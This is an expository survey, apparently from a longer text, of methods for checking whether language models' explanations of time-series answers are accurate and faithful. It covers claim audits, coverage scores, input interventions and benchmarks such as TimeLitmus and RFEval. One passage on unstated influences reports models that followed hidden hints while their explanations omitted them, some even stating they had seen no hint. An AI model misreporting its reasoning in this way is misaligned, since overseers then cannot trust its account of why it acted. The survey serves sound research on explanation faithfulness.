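A caption with an accuracy of 1 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.59, while one with an accuracy of 0.5 and a recall of 1 scores 0.77. The ordinary F1 formula would give both 0.67. Neither accuracy nor recall appears to penalise numbers that are absent from the reference, so a caption could raise its score by listing most of the series.

A companion measure in CaTS-Bench checks any average, maximum or minimum in a caption against the series and ignores omissions. Its results can differ considerably from the numerical score. When QwenVL wrote its captions using a Python program, about 99% of these statistics were correct, but its numerical score was only 0.64. Gemini 2.0 Flash got the average right 89% of the time but scored 0.76 because its captions shared more figures with the references.

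Counting one event twice can make a score too low or too high. The incomplete explanation says that requests jumped to 48 at hour 6 and were back at 22 an hour later. An extractor might record this spike as two mentions, a rise at hour 6 and a fall at hour 7. If each listed event can match only one mention, the extra mention reduces precision to 0.5. If both mentions can match the spike, dividing matched mentions by listed events gives full coverage, even though the explanation omits the lasting fall.

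Something similar may have happened in TSQueryBench. On the 25 series of 100 steps, Gemma 4 gave the correct number of anomalies only 14 times, yet its average F1 was 0.991. No series has more than ten anomalies, so a list of the wrong length should score at most 20/21, or 0.952, and eleven such lists would limit the average to 0.979. Either Gemma sometimes stated a number that differed from the length of its own list, or the scoring let two reported positions match the same anomaly. In the second case, with a tolerance of two steps, a model could get credit for reporting both the jump to a spike and the drop back down.

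## Checking each claim against the series

A claim audit checks each statement in an explanation against the series to find the ones that are wrong. It needs no reference answer and, unlike a coverage score, no list of events to look for in the explanation.

### From sentences to labelled claims

Chen and colleagues had a model judge carry out an audit of this kind. It has three steps:

1. Split the explanation into atomic claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. "Requests jumped from 21 to 48 at hour 6" contains a starting value, a peak and a time. Merge claims that repeat one another.
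2. Set aside whatever the series cannot settle, such as the final answer, predictions, recommendations and outside facts. The claim that a server failed belongs here.
3. Label each remaining claim as supported or contradicted, and cite the numbers that decide it.

The judge also had a third label, "not verifiable", for claims about the series that turned out to be uncheckable.

Here is the audit of the inaccurate explanation of the website's traffic, which gets the hour and the size of the spike wrong.

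| Claim | What the series shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Requests spiked at hour 3 | 20 requests, down from 21 | Contradicted |
| They tripled | They never even reached 2.5 times the previous hour's figure | Contradicted |
| They reached 63 | The highest value is 48 | Contradicted |
| The spike lasted a single hour | The only spike, at hour 6, lasted one hour | Depends on the reading |
| Requests settled at a lower level from hour 10 | 12, 11 and 12, after 23 at hour 9 | Supported |
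| The new level was about 12 | The average is 11.67 | Supported |
| The earlier level was 21 | The average is 21.25 without the spike | Supported |

The fourth claim is true of the spike at hour 6 if read alone, but in its sentence it describes a spike at hour 3 that never happened. The explanation therefore has either three or four supported claims out of seven, depending on the reading. An auditor who treated everything about the spike as one claim would count three out of four. *DecMetrics* (2025), which proposes ways to score how well a text has been split into claims, cites earlier evidence that fact-checking results depend on the splitting method. It also warns that paraphrases of the same fact can inflate the count of supported claims, which is a good reason to merge repetitions.

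Judging the parts of a claim separately can also lose the meaning of the whole. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured this for claims checked against written documents. They split each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, then had a model look for evidence for each part. In the worst case, accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower than when the model judged the claim directly. Rechecking the evidence against the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

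The same thing could happen with the sentence "Requests fell by 45% at hour 7". Requests fell by 54% at hour 7, and the 45% fall was the lasting one from hour 10. But "requests fell at hour 7" and "requests fell by 45%" would each pass if checked separately. A judge should therefore see the whole sentence when it labels each piece.

### An audit of two systems

Chen and colleagues audited the explanations that TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL gave with their answers to questions about time series. The questions covered six tasks, including forecasting, detecting anomalies and comparing series. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the series but not the correct answer, so it could not favour a description because it led to that answer.

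The judge found support for 49.4% of TimeOmni-1's claims and 50.1% of TimeOmni-VL's. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the rest were contradicted and how many were uncheckable. TimeOmni-VL receives the series as an image, which makes exact values hard to read, and the judge's prompt set no tolerance for small errors. But TimeOmni-1 receives the numbers as text and did no better, so misread plots cannot fully explain the unsupported claims.

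TimeOmni-1's claims were supported less often in forecasting and comparisons than in anomaly detection. TimeOmni-VL's claims were supported least often in anomaly detection, even though it answered 70.9% of those questions correctly, more than any of the other three systems in the study. This suggests that a correct answer is weak evidence that the accompanying description is accurate.

### Grounding, valid inference and agreement with the answer

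The judge also applied three tests to each explanation as a whole:

- Grounding: are the stated premises true of the series? The standard was strict, so one bad premise could fail an otherwise accurate explanation.
- Valid inference: do the key steps follow from the stated premises, even if those premises are false?
- Agreement with the answer: does the explanation reach the same conclusion as the system's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct?

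| Explanations that passed | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Valid inference | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Agreement with the answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

In one published case, TimeOmni-1 was asked which of two series had the larger amplitude (maximum minus minimum). It correctly calculated amplitudes of 14 for the first series and 7.29 for the second, but then concluded that the second was larger and gave that as its answer. The explanation passes a check of its figures against the series and a check of its conclusion against the answer, but fails a check of whether the conclusion follows from the figures.

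In another case, TimeOmni-1 failed in all three ways. Asked for the approximate amplitude of a series' recurring peaks, it wrote that the peak was 3.2724, at position 72. The value at position 72 was 0.2344, and the maximum was at position 100. It then treated this single maximum as the amplitude of the recurring peaks without checking that other peaks were similar. In its explanation it chose "about 3.0", the correct option, but its final answer was "less than 1.0".

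The pass rates show that explanations often pass one test and fail another. Only 2.1% of TimeOmni-1's explanations passed the grounding test, and at least 25% failed it despite reasoning validly from their premises. For TimeOmni-VL, at least 58% of explanations agreed with the final answer but failed the inference test.

A judge that cannot see the series can assess only whether an explanation's statements support its answer. In *TimeOmni-o1*, which describes a different system despite the name, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 1 to 5 how well each explanation justified the system's answer. The judge could not see the series and was told to ignore whether the answer was correct. Explanations averaged 4.90 for correct answers and still averaged 4.43 for wrong ones.

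### Why so few whole explanations pass

The more claims an explanation makes, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If the claims are independent and each is right with probability p, all n are right with probability pⁿ. For five claims that are each right half the time, that probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

| Chance that each claim is right | 1 claim | 3 claims | 5 claims | 10 claims |
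|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

The two systems' claims were supported about equally often, but 11.2% of TimeOmni-VL's explanations passed the grounding test, compared with 2.1% of TimeOmni-1's. The number of claims per explanation could alone produce that gap. If claims were independent, these pass rates would correspond to about 3.2 claims per explanation for TimeOmni-VL and about 5.5 for TimeOmni-1.

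Real claims are not independent. In the inaccurate explanation of the website's traffic, the wrong hour, the wrong peak and the wrong multiple all belong to one misreported spike. When errors cluster like this, more explanations contain none, so the real numbers of claims could be higher than these estimates. A strict pass rate is still useful where a single false figure would do harm. Comparisons between systems also need the share of claims supported and the average number of claims, because a system could otherwise raise its pass rate just by making fewer claims.

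The pass rate also depends on the rule for failing an explanation. Zhang and colleagues had two doctoral students review 1,000 of the reasoning examples in their dataset, most of which they had collected from earlier datasets. An example failed only if it had a definite defect, such as a statement that directly contradicted the data. On average, 93.3% of the examples for questions and 97.7% of those for forecasts passed, and the reviewers agreed 96.6% of the time.

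Those rates are not comparable with 2.1% and 11.2%. The students reviewed examples meant for training and testing a model, whereas Chen and colleagues audited what systems wrote on their own. The burden of proof also differed. One example describes a brain recording as having "relatively slow oscillations with large amplitude variations", which is too vague for the data to contradict directly. The reviewers also worked from summary statistics and a thinned-out version of each series, which might omit a value that an example cited.

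### How well the judge agreed with a person

To validate the judge, Chen and colleagues had an annotator label 240 claims and 100 whole explanations from both systems and all six tasks. The annotator could not see the judge's labels, the correct answer, whether the system had answered correctly or which system had written the explanation.

| Task | Number | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
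| Grounding of single claims | 240 | 95.8% | 0.920 |
| Grounding of whole explanations | 100 | 98.0% | 0.969 |
| Valid inference | 100 | 89.0% | 0.837 |
| Agreement with the answer | 100 | 94.0% | 0.895 |

This agreement is much better than in the study by Feustel and colleagues, where human raters agreed on factual correctness barely more than chance. Asking about one small claim at a time, with the numbers at hand, probably makes the task easier. Agreement was lowest for inference, where the annotator and the judge disagreed on 11 explanations in 100.

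The validation used only one annotator, so it couldn't test whether two people would agree. The annotator labelled claims that had already been extracted, so the validation didn't measure how many claims the judge overlooked. The judge and the annotator disagreed in only two cases out of 100, but TimeOmni-1's pass rate for grounding was also only about two in 100. A few wrong verdicts could therefore halve or double that rate, though they couldn't make it high.

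### Claims a program can check

A program can check many claims without judgement once they are stated precisely. For example, it would never call 7.29 larger than 14. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, concludes that claims which count, aggregate or compare require computation, because similarity of meaning is not enough to verify them.

Zhou and colleagues use a model to extract the averages and other statistics from captions, and a program to compare each one with its true value. The program accepts an error of up to 5% to allow for rounding. Wang and colleagues used similar rules to check the answers in TS-Skill. Their program checks that the model generated code when it was supposed to, and that the value, unit and type of statistic in the answer match the computed result.

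The same tolerance doesn't suit every claim. A 5% tolerance would let an explanation report the website's peak as 46 instead of 48, which is harmless for most purposes. For times, it would reject hour 5 in place of hour 6 but accept hour 104 in place of hour 100, so times need a tolerance in hours or steps.

A harder problem is deciding what to compute. According to *SoK*, the difficulty with real-world numerical claims lies less in the arithmetic than in recovering the intended measure. The website's lasting fall is a good example:

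| What the fall compares | Size of the fall |
|---|---|
| Average of hours 10 to 12 with the earlier average, without the spike | 45% |
| Hour 10 with hour 9 | 48% |
| Average of hours 10 to 12 with the earlier average, including the spike | 52% |

All three figures are correct, but a program that checks for 45% with a 5% tolerance would reject the other two. A model still has to identify which comparison the sentence makes, and if it chooses wrongly, the program will give a precise result for the wrong claim.

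### Vague words and selected periods

Words such as "stable" have no agreed numerical definition. *SlopeSeeker* (Bendeck, Bromley and Setlur, 2024) asked 80 people to match 41 words for trends, including "stable", "falling" and "soaring", to arrows at different angles. Each word covered a range of angles, and the ranges overlapped. The best word also depends on the chart's shape. People would call a line at 45 degrees on a square chart "ascending". On a chart three times as wide as it is tall, the same line appears at only 18 degrees, and "growing" fits better. In a smaller experiment, people labelled a single shape "valley", "trough", "spike" and "crash".

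The meaning of a claim also depends on the period it covers. *ShapeTalk* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding patterns by describing them, requires users to fix the window length, partly because one word can refer to different patterns at different time scales. The website's traffic was stable from hour 1 to hour 5 and from hour 10 to hour 12, but not over the whole record. An explanation that said only "traffic was stable" could be supported or contradicted, depending on which hours the judge assumed. *SoK* reports no accepted formal way to specify the period of a claim like "unemployment is falling".

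People can also choose a period in order to mislead. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) pairs time series with 304 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. One claim, which Boris Johnson made in 2021, is paired with data on British emissions and economic growth. Gemini 2.5 Pro found support for it in the figures for 1990 to 2019. The annotators used 1990 to 2020, which includes the first year of the pandemic, and reached a different conclusion. *TSVer* therefore has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which an audit with only "supported" and "contradicted" lacks.

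Written rules can settle some of these cases in advance. *LLaTiSA* (2026) instructs the checking model to accept a description of a pattern if it matches the trend in the relevant window, and to reject it if the real trend is the opposite or if the description extends a short fluctuation to the whole series. Such rules make verdicts more consistent, but choosing different rules would change the share of claims counted as supported.

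### Accurate explanations that still fail

The audit checks only the claims an explanation makes, so the incomplete explanation of the website's traffic would pass with every claim supported, even though it omits the lasting fall. Finding that omission requires a coverage score.

The speculative explanation would also get full marks, because its figures are all correct and the audit sets aside its claim that a server had failed. The most harmful statement in an explanation may therefore not affect its score. One remedy is to report how many claims were set aside, or to list them for someone with access to other records, such as the server logs. *LLaTiSA* has its checker test whether a stated cause fits the data, so a change "due to sunrise" should coincide with a rise. This test can expose a cause whose timing is wrong, but it can't confirm a cause, because anything that happened at hour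 10 would fit the fall in traffic equally well.

The disconnected explanation passes all three of Chen and colleagues' tests, although the values it cites for hours 11 and 12 did not influence the answer. Detecting this requires changing those values and running the model again, as Chen and colleagues did elsewhere in their study.

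## Changing the input to test the reasons a model gives

The disconnected explanation gives hours 11 and 12 as its reason for calling the fall in traffic lasting, but readers can't tell from its text that those values did not influence the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) points out that the reasoning that led to a model's prediction is usually unknown. Researchers therefore make a change to the input, called an intervention, and observe its effect on the prediction.

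### Changing the cited values

An intervention that tests a stated reason has four steps:

1. Find a reason in the explanation that refers to part of the input.
2. Change that part so that a different answer becomes correct, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the model on the new input without showing it the original.
4. Compare the two answers.

Here is the test for the website's model, with a harmless change added as a control:

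| Change to the series | Answer if the stated reason is real | Answer from the disconnected model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lasting | Lasting |
| Hours 11 and 12 raised to 22 and 21 | Temporary | Lasting |
| Hour 2 lowered from 21 to 20 | Lasting | Lasting |

The control matters because some models change their answers after almost any edit. If a model switched to "temporary" in both of the last two rows, its switch in the second row would be weak evidence that it used hours 11 and 12.

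The second step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the operator asks whether anything unusual happened, and the model answers yes and cites the spike. If the spike is removed, the fall is still in the data, so "yes" is still correct. An unchanged answer therefore would not show that the spike was irrelevant.

A single change to the input rarely shows whether the model's stated reasons are correct, so it makes sense to test many. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns descriptions of a model's internal states, proposes crediting an explanation in proportion to the number of correct predictions it makes about changed cases. It also requires that the test be able to show the explanation is wrong.

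### Influences that the explanation omits

Changing the factor that a model cites can show that the stated reason is false, but it can't reveal a real influence that the explanation omits. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such influences exist. They added text to the prompt that hinted at a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the hint, but their explanations didn't mention it. Later work found the same behaviour in models trained to reason at length, some of which generated text saying they had seen no hint even though they had used it.

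Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, turned this into an automatic test. They inserted words into a text until the model's prediction changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned those words. In one example, the model had to decide how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" related to a description of a man in a black suit. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the sentence changed the prediction from "neutral" to "contradiction". The model explained that a man is not a tall person and did not mention the colour.

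The test found an unfaithful explanation of this kind for 31% to 59% of items, depending on the model and dataset. Atanasova and colleagues warn that these are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only explanations of changed predictions and depends on finding words that change them. An inserted word may also change the prediction indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text.

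Researchers still use the test. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) makes 20 random insertions per item and searches the explanation for the inserted word. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an unchanged prediction provides no information in this test, whereas when a factor cited in the explanation is changed, an unchanged prediction is the main sign that the explanation is unfaithful. A model that copied its whole input into every explanation would always pass the word search, as would a time-series explanation that listed every value.

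### Interventions on the reasoning itself

Researchers can also change the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, without changing the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or added a mistake to it, then asked for the answer. On algebra problems, the model's answers with the full reasoning and with no reasoning differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of easier questions, they differed less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model would have reached the same answer anyway.

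This result is harder to interpret because the test tends to make a model's reasoning on easy questions look unfaithful. A model that already knows the answer doesn't need its written steps, and this model answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly without writing any reasoning, but only 28% of the algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examines whether that pattern holds in other families of models and, as its title suggests, whether the measure partly reflects accuracy.

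Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, used a stronger intervention: they placed a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. An output counted as faithful if it met two conditions. First, both with and without the flawed argument, the reasoning and answer had to agree, or the model had to explain why it changed its mind. Second, the flawed argument had to change either the answer or the conclusion of the reasoning.

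Across 7,186 questions and twelve open models, 49.7% of the evaluated cases were unfaithful. The most common failure was inconsistency after the intervention, such as continuing the flawed argument and then giving a different answer without comment. Such a change is good evidence that the written argument did not produce the answer. Faithfulness had almost no relation to accuracy once Han and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and tasks. Faithfulness fell from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another when developers added reinforcement learning after training on worked examples.

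The second condition is questionable because it can fail a model for openly rejecting a false statement, which is what an operator would want it to do. Suppose someone inserts "traffic had recovered by hour 12" into the reasoning of the website's model. The model could point out the error and return to its original answer. This output would fail under Han and colleagues' definition because neither the conclusion nor the answer has changed.

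*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven automatic methods for judging whether individual chains of thought are faithful against expert labels. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains, looking for signs such as skipped steps or an argument built to fit a conclusion. They judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct answers. Model judges usually agreed best with the experts. Planting mistakes in the reasoning worked about as well as the model judges on some algebra problems, where each step depends on the last, but much less well where the altered step was not essential.

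The judges' success is less impressive than it looks because they read the same text that the experts labelled. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's real reasoning is unobservable, so the experts labelled what they could see in the text. An intervention could detect that a model ignored its own well-written argument and still count as wrong because the experts had found nothing suspicious. The experts agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), but they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. None of these benchmarks uses time series.

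### Predictions about share prices and traffic

TimeLitmus, a benchmark by Gong and colleagues, changes the input to test models' explanations of time series. It contains 4,856 records, 3,000 on finance and 1,856 on traffic. In the finance questions, a model receives a company's recent share prices, returns and trading volume, along with a news event, and predicts a strong or weak rise or fall. In the traffic questions, it receives a description of a reported incident and road-sensor readings from the hour before the report, and predicts minimal, moderate or severe disruption. The model also explains each prediction.

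The central test uses 546 pairs of inputs. In 436 pairs, only the series changes. For example, better-than-expected earnings should produce a strong rise after a quiet month, but only a weak one if the price has already climbed because investors expected good news. In the other 110 pairs, only the event changes. The two inputs in a pair always have different correct answers, and the model sees them separately, with no indication that they are paired.

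Gong and colleagues calculate two rates. For each pair i, Cᵢ is 1 if at least one of the two explanations cites the changed factor, and 0 otherwise. Bᵢ is 1 if both predictions match the benchmark's labels, and 0 otherwise. With N pairs:

Citation Rate = Σ Cᵢ / N

Claim-Supported Dependence Rate = Σ CᵢBᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

The second rate, the Claim-Supported Dependence Rate, is the share of pairs with a citation in which the model also got both predictions right. On the 136 traffic pairs with a changed series, GPT-5.4's Citation Rate of 96.3% corresponds to 131 pairs with a citation. Its Claim-Supported Dependence Rate of 9.2% corresponds to 12 of those 131 pairs.

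| Changes to the series | Traffic: cited | Traffic: supported | Finance: cited | Finance: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 94.1% | 18.8% | 22.3% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9% | 21.6% | 11.0% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.3% | 8.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 99.3% | 11.1% | 54.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 98.5% | 17.2% | 22.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.3% | 9.2% | 38.0% | 3.5% |
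| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 11.0% | 39.3% | 16.1% |
| GLM-5 | 100.0% | 4.4% | 53.3% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.8% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 14.6% |

In the traffic cases, most models nearly always cited the changed factor, but their predictions rarely supported the citation. Five of the models got both predictions in a pair right no more often than random guessing among three answers would, which is one pair in nine, or 11%.

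When the event changed instead, most models cited it nearly every time, as one would expect in an explanation of how an event will affect prices or traffic. Support varied widely, with Qwen-Plus reaching 61.3% in finance but only 13.3% in traffic, where there were 30 such pairs.

When a model cites the factor in every pair, its Claim-Supported Dependence Rate is the share of pairs it gets right, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6's 11.0% in traffic. Comparing pairs with and without a citation is a better way to test whether citations are informative. The finance figures allow this comparison because the models often failed to mention the state of the market. Across all ten models, both predictions were correct in about 13% of the pairs with a citation and 6% of the pairs without one, and every model did better on the pairs with a citation. Citing the factor was therefore some evidence of using it,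 although the pairs with citations may also have been easier. In traffic, only the two small Qwen models often omitted the factor, and they did better on the pairs without a citation.

Gong and colleagues also measure evidence recall, the share of the required factors that an explanation names. A traffic explanation might need to mention both a recent loss of speed and a blocked lane. Naming the right evidence and predicting correctly from it seem to be largely separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest recall in traffic, at 86.1%, compared with 49.5% for DeepSeek v4 Flash, but DeepSeek's predictions supported its citations more often when the series changed (18.8% against 11.0%). Further training on ordinary predictions slightly raised Qwen3.5-4B's recall in finance, from 50.6% to 52.0%, while the share of series pairs it got right fell from 9.3% to 6.7%.

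### One answer for an upgrade and a downgrade

MiniMax-M3 failed on one finance pair that gave it the same 30 days of data twice, with different analyst ratings. The share price fell from 100 to 89.8 on an adjusted scale over those days. In the first version, an analyst downgraded the share to "Underperform", and in the second, an analyst upgraded it to 4.5 stars. MiniMax-M3 correctly described the downgrade as negative and the upgrade as positive, but it predicted "strong downward" both times, although the benchmark's label for the upgrade is "strong upward".

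The pair counts as a citation without support because the second run shows that the downgrade was not necessary for the model to predict a fall. A reader who saw only the first explanation would find nothing wrong with it, since a downgrade is a sensible reason to expect a fall.

It does not show that the analyst's opinion had no influence. The upgrade might have made MiniMax-M3 much less confident of a fall without changing its final choice, perhaps because the recent decline outweighed it. Gong and colleagues looked for hidden effects of this kind in the two Qwen3.5 models, whose output probabilities they could read. They removed part of the input and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

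importance = log P(correct answer, full input) − log P(correct answer, part removed)

For Qwen3.5-4B in finance, the importance of the event text averaged 0.068, which means that removing the text typically lowered the probability by about 7%. After training on ordinary predictions, the importance was 0.287, a drop of about 25%, but the model got only 13.8% of the event pairs right, the same as before training. An input can thus affect a model's confidence more without improving its paired predictions.

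### Ignoring a factor or misjudging its effect

The Claim-Supported Dependence Rate has a more basic problem, because it requires correct answers as well as a response to the change. Suppose that the labels for a traffic pair are "moderate" and "severe":

| First prediction | Second prediction | Did the prediction respond? | Counts as support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Severe | Yes | Yes |
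| Minimal | Moderate | Yes, in the right direction | No |
| Severe | Severe | No | No |

The model in the second row underestimated the disruption both times, but it used the factor it cited, so its explanation may be faithful. The measure does not distinguish this model from the one in the third row, which ignored the change. A low rate can therefore result from unfaithful explanations, poor forecasting or both.

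The share of pairs with two correct predictions helps to separate these possibilities. If success on one half of a pair were unrelated to success on the other, this share would equal the product of the two accuracies. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on changes to the finance series, that product is 22.9%, but the model got both halves right in only 7.0% of pairs. All ten models scored below the product on these pairs, by 6 to 16 percentage points. A model that gives the same answer to both halves would produce this pattern, because it can never get both right. The finance results are therefore good evidence that the models often failed to respond to the state of the market, whatever their general ability.

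The traffic results, which include the most striking gap between citation and support, are harder to interpret. The share of correct pairs was within 5 points of the product for every model, so low accuracy on the separate predictions could explain the low share. But a model that favours one answer can also have a low product. GPT-5.4's figures imply that it was right about 75% of the time on one half of the traffic pairs and 12% on the other, as would be expected if it usually gave the same answer.

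When Gong and colleagues showed the models two traffic scenarios together, the models correctly identified whether the disruption should increase or decrease in 80% to 92% of cases. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 50%. Showing the scenarios together makes the task easier because it reveals what has changed. Still, failing to recognize the direction of the factor's effect is not a convincing explanation for most of the failures.

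### People on the same questions

Three people who had not helped build the benchmark each answered a sample of 200 questions. Like the models, they saw the two halves of a pair separately. For each measure, the table compares their average with that measure's best model on the same questions.

| | People, finance | Best model, finance | People, traffic | Best model, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
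| Ordinary predictions | 71.7% | 55.0% | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| Pairs with a changed series | 53.3% | 20.0% | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| Similar real cases with different answers | 36.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% | 15.0% |

People did better than the models throughout, so the questions contain enough information to answer them more accurately than the models did. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 20 pairs with a changed series in each domain, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

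The human results also show how demanding the measure is. If these people had cited the changed factor in every explanation, their Claim-Supported Dependence Rates would have been 53.3% and 46.7%. In the remaining pairs, they would more likely have considered the right factor and misjudged its effect than invented their reasons. Human performance is therefore a fairer benchmark for the models than 100%.

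Some of those human errors may also be reasonable disagreements with the labels. For the controlled pairs, the labels come from rules that Gong and colleagues based on research in finance and traffic flow, not from what happened next. This is hard to avoid, because nobody can observe how a share price would have responded to the same news after a different month of trading. In the finance rules, the event determines the direction of the response and the state of the market determines its strength. Real returns support the distinction between strong and weak responses on average, but it may not hold in every case.

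The rule's traffic labels matched later sensor readings in 194 of the 232 cases that the researchers could check, or 83.6%. If the disagreements were independent, even a perfect forecaster of real traffic would match both labels in only about 70% of pairs. A model that cites a factor but weighs it differently from the rule will look unfaithful, even if its forecast is better.

On a matched set of traffic questions, eight of the ten models were more accurate without the description of the incident, by up to 50 percentage points. The other two were unaffected. An explanation that cites the incident may therefore be faithful even if the description led the model to a wrong answer.

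### Six changes to a series

Chen and colleagues changed the input more drastically. They tested four systems built for time-series questions on COMMON-TSQA, a set of 2,600 questions they combined from existing benchmarks. They repeated every question with six changes to the series, keeping the wording and answer options the same. The last three columns give accuracy against the original correct answer.

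| Intervention | What happens to the series | ChatTS, patterns | ChatTS, anomalies | TimeOmni-VL, anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original values | 59.9% | 62.5% | 70.9% |
| Shuffle | Same values in random order | 48.2% | 68.9% | 56.5% |
| Flat | Every value becomes the average | 23.8% | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| Noise | Random values with a similar average and spread | 45.8% | 58.6% | 46.7% |
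| Swap | A comparable series from another question | 59.1% | 54.4% | 47.0% |
| Answer-only | No series at all | 59.2% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Zero | Every value becomes 0 | 23.8% | 45.6% | 45.6% |

ChatTS recognised patterns almost as accurately without the series (59.2%) as with it (59.9%). Removing the series still changed 30.5% of its answers, which suggests that it doesn't answer from the wording of the question alone. Among the questions it answered validly both times, 14.1% went from right to wrong and 12.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. Another 3.5% or so went from one wrong answer to another.

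ChatTS therefore responded to the series, but the series hardly helped it find the right answer. TimeOmni-VL was even less stable, changing 48% of its answers on the same task with almost no change in accuracy. Some answers may have changed because the prompt looked different, so a control with harmless edits would be useful here too. An accuracy score alone can't show this instability because it doesn't record which answers changed.

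Scores can also make a system look more capable than it is. When not given the series, ChatTS called every one anomalous and got 54.4% of the anomaly questions right, because 54.4% of the series were anomalous. The other three systems called every series normal. ChatTS scored higher with the values in random order than with the original series, so it does not seem to have relied much on the order of events. That is a reason for operators to doubt such a system when it justifies its answer by when something happened.

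In one intervention, TimeOmni-1 received only the average of the past values, and its forecasting error fell from 1.74 to 1.32. Its forecasts moved closer to the past average, which is often a safe guess. If the system had explained its original forecasts by a recent trend, that explanation might well have been faithful, even though the trend was not making the forecasts more accurate.

### When a changed answer is correct

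ChatTS's pattern score on flat series was only 23.8%, but the scoring may be unfair because the researchers still use the original series' answers. If the original series was rising and the new one is flat, a system loses a mark for correctly reporting no trend.

Chen and colleagues studied this problem using questions that compare two or more series, for which they could often calculate the new correct answer exactly. Suppose a question asks which of two series has the larger range. Flattening both makes each range zero, so the correct answer becomes a tie. Answering "tie" then counts as a correct update, while repeating the original correct answer counts as a stale answer. The last two columns of the table cover only the cases in which the correct answer changed.

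| System | Accuracy, original answers | Accuracy, recalculated answers | Correct updates | Stale answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeOmni-1 | 42% | 73% | 79% | 15% |
| ChatTS | 30% | 68% | 83% | 6% |
| Time-MQA | 33% | 49% | 51% | 18% |
| TimeOmni-VL | 39% | 74% | 78% | 6% |

The systems look much better when the answers are recalculated. Most of the apparent damage from the interventions was an appropriate response to new data.

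These figures somewhat overstate the systems' ability, because more than two-thirds of the changed answers come from the flat and zero series, and a system needs little skill to see that two rows of zeros are equal. Swapping in a different real series is a harder test. On this test, the systems updated their answers correctly in 45% to 67% of cases and gave stale answers in 16% to 27%.

A correct update shows that the answer depended on the series, but it doesn't show that the model used the reasons it gave. TimeOmni-1 updated correctly in 79% of these cases, though only about half of the claims in its explanations had passed the audit against the original series. To test the reasons too, researchers would have to change the feature that each explanation cites, as Gong and colleagues did, and recalculate the correct answer each time.

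## Testing whether an explanation helps its reader

An explanation can accurately state the reasons a model used and still not help its reader. Measured helpfulness is the difference an explanation makes to its reader's performance on a task. It can be negative even when rated helpfulness is high.

Suppose 100 operators see the website's twelve hourly counts and must decide whether the site needs attention now. Half of them also receive the incomplete explanation, which reports the spike but omits the lasting fall. If 40 of the 50 operators without the explanation decide correctly, compared with 30 of the 50 who have it, its measured helpfulness is 60% − 80% = −20 percentage points. The operators who received the explanation might still rate it 4 out of 5, because it is clear and everything in it is true.

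Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out that ratings of preference and trust may predict whether people intend to pay attention to a system at all. But they argue that designers should aim for the right amount of trust, since people who trust a system too much miss its errors and those who trust it too little ignore its good advice.

### Predicting a forecast from its explanation

Simulatability is how well a reader who has the explanation can predict what the explained model will output. In XForecast, Aksu and colleagues adapted this idea to forecasts, with GPT-4 standing in for a human reader. Their basic test, direct simulatability, has four steps:

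1. A forecasting model receives the history of a series and makes a forecast.
2. A language model receives the history and the forecast, and writes an explanation.
3. The reader receives the history and the explanation, but not the forecast, and predicts what the forecast was.
4. The researchers measure the distance between the reader's prediction and the forecast.

The test measures how well the reader understands the model, so a reader who correctly predicts the model's forecast scores well even if that forecast is inaccurate.

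An explanation might fit one series closely and say nothing about how the model treats others. Aksu and colleagues therefore added a second test, synthetic simulatability:

1. GPT-4 reads the explanation and writes a Python function that generates a new series to match it.
2. The forecasting model makes a forecast for the new series.
3. The reader receives the new history with the original explanation, and predicts the new forecast.
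4. The researchers measure the distance as before.

They measured distance with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which is the average over all forecast steps of

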